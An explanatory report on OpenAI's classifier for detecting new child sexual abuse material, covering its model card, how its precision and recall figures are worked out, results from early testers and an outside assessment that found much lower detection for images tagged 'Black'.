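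Documentation like this is rare. Tech Policy Press counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for finding new CSAM. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) later assessed the card in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. They write that no other developer of such classifiers publishes a model card, and they praise this one's detail on the tradeoff between precision and recall.

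OpenAI estimated that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 10,000 images and 2,000 were abusive, the new one would flag 5,200 for people to review and still find about 2,000. Precision would rise from 20% to about 38%, which fits OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. Recall can't be calculated from these figures because they leave out abusive images that both tools missed.

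Three companies that tested the classifier early reported results that can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is its precision at a high threshold. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that also depends on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is its recall on one kind of material.

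The most important finding in the outside assessment is that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged "Black", compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Its miss rate for that group, 38.7%, was 2.5 to 4 times its rates for the others. Even with only 100 images in each group, a difference that large would be unlikely to be due to chance, and an overall recall figure would not have shown it.

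Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags are imperfect labels. They also note that the result matters for real children only to the extent that the test images resemble real cases. The cause of the poor detection is harder to establish. It could come from too few training examples, poor image quality or differences in the kinds of abuse shown. OpenAI could test these explanations by comparing images of similar quality and content across the groups, then adding training examples where the classifier still does worse. Competitors don't publish the same figures, so a buyer can't tell whether their classifiers protect Black children any better.
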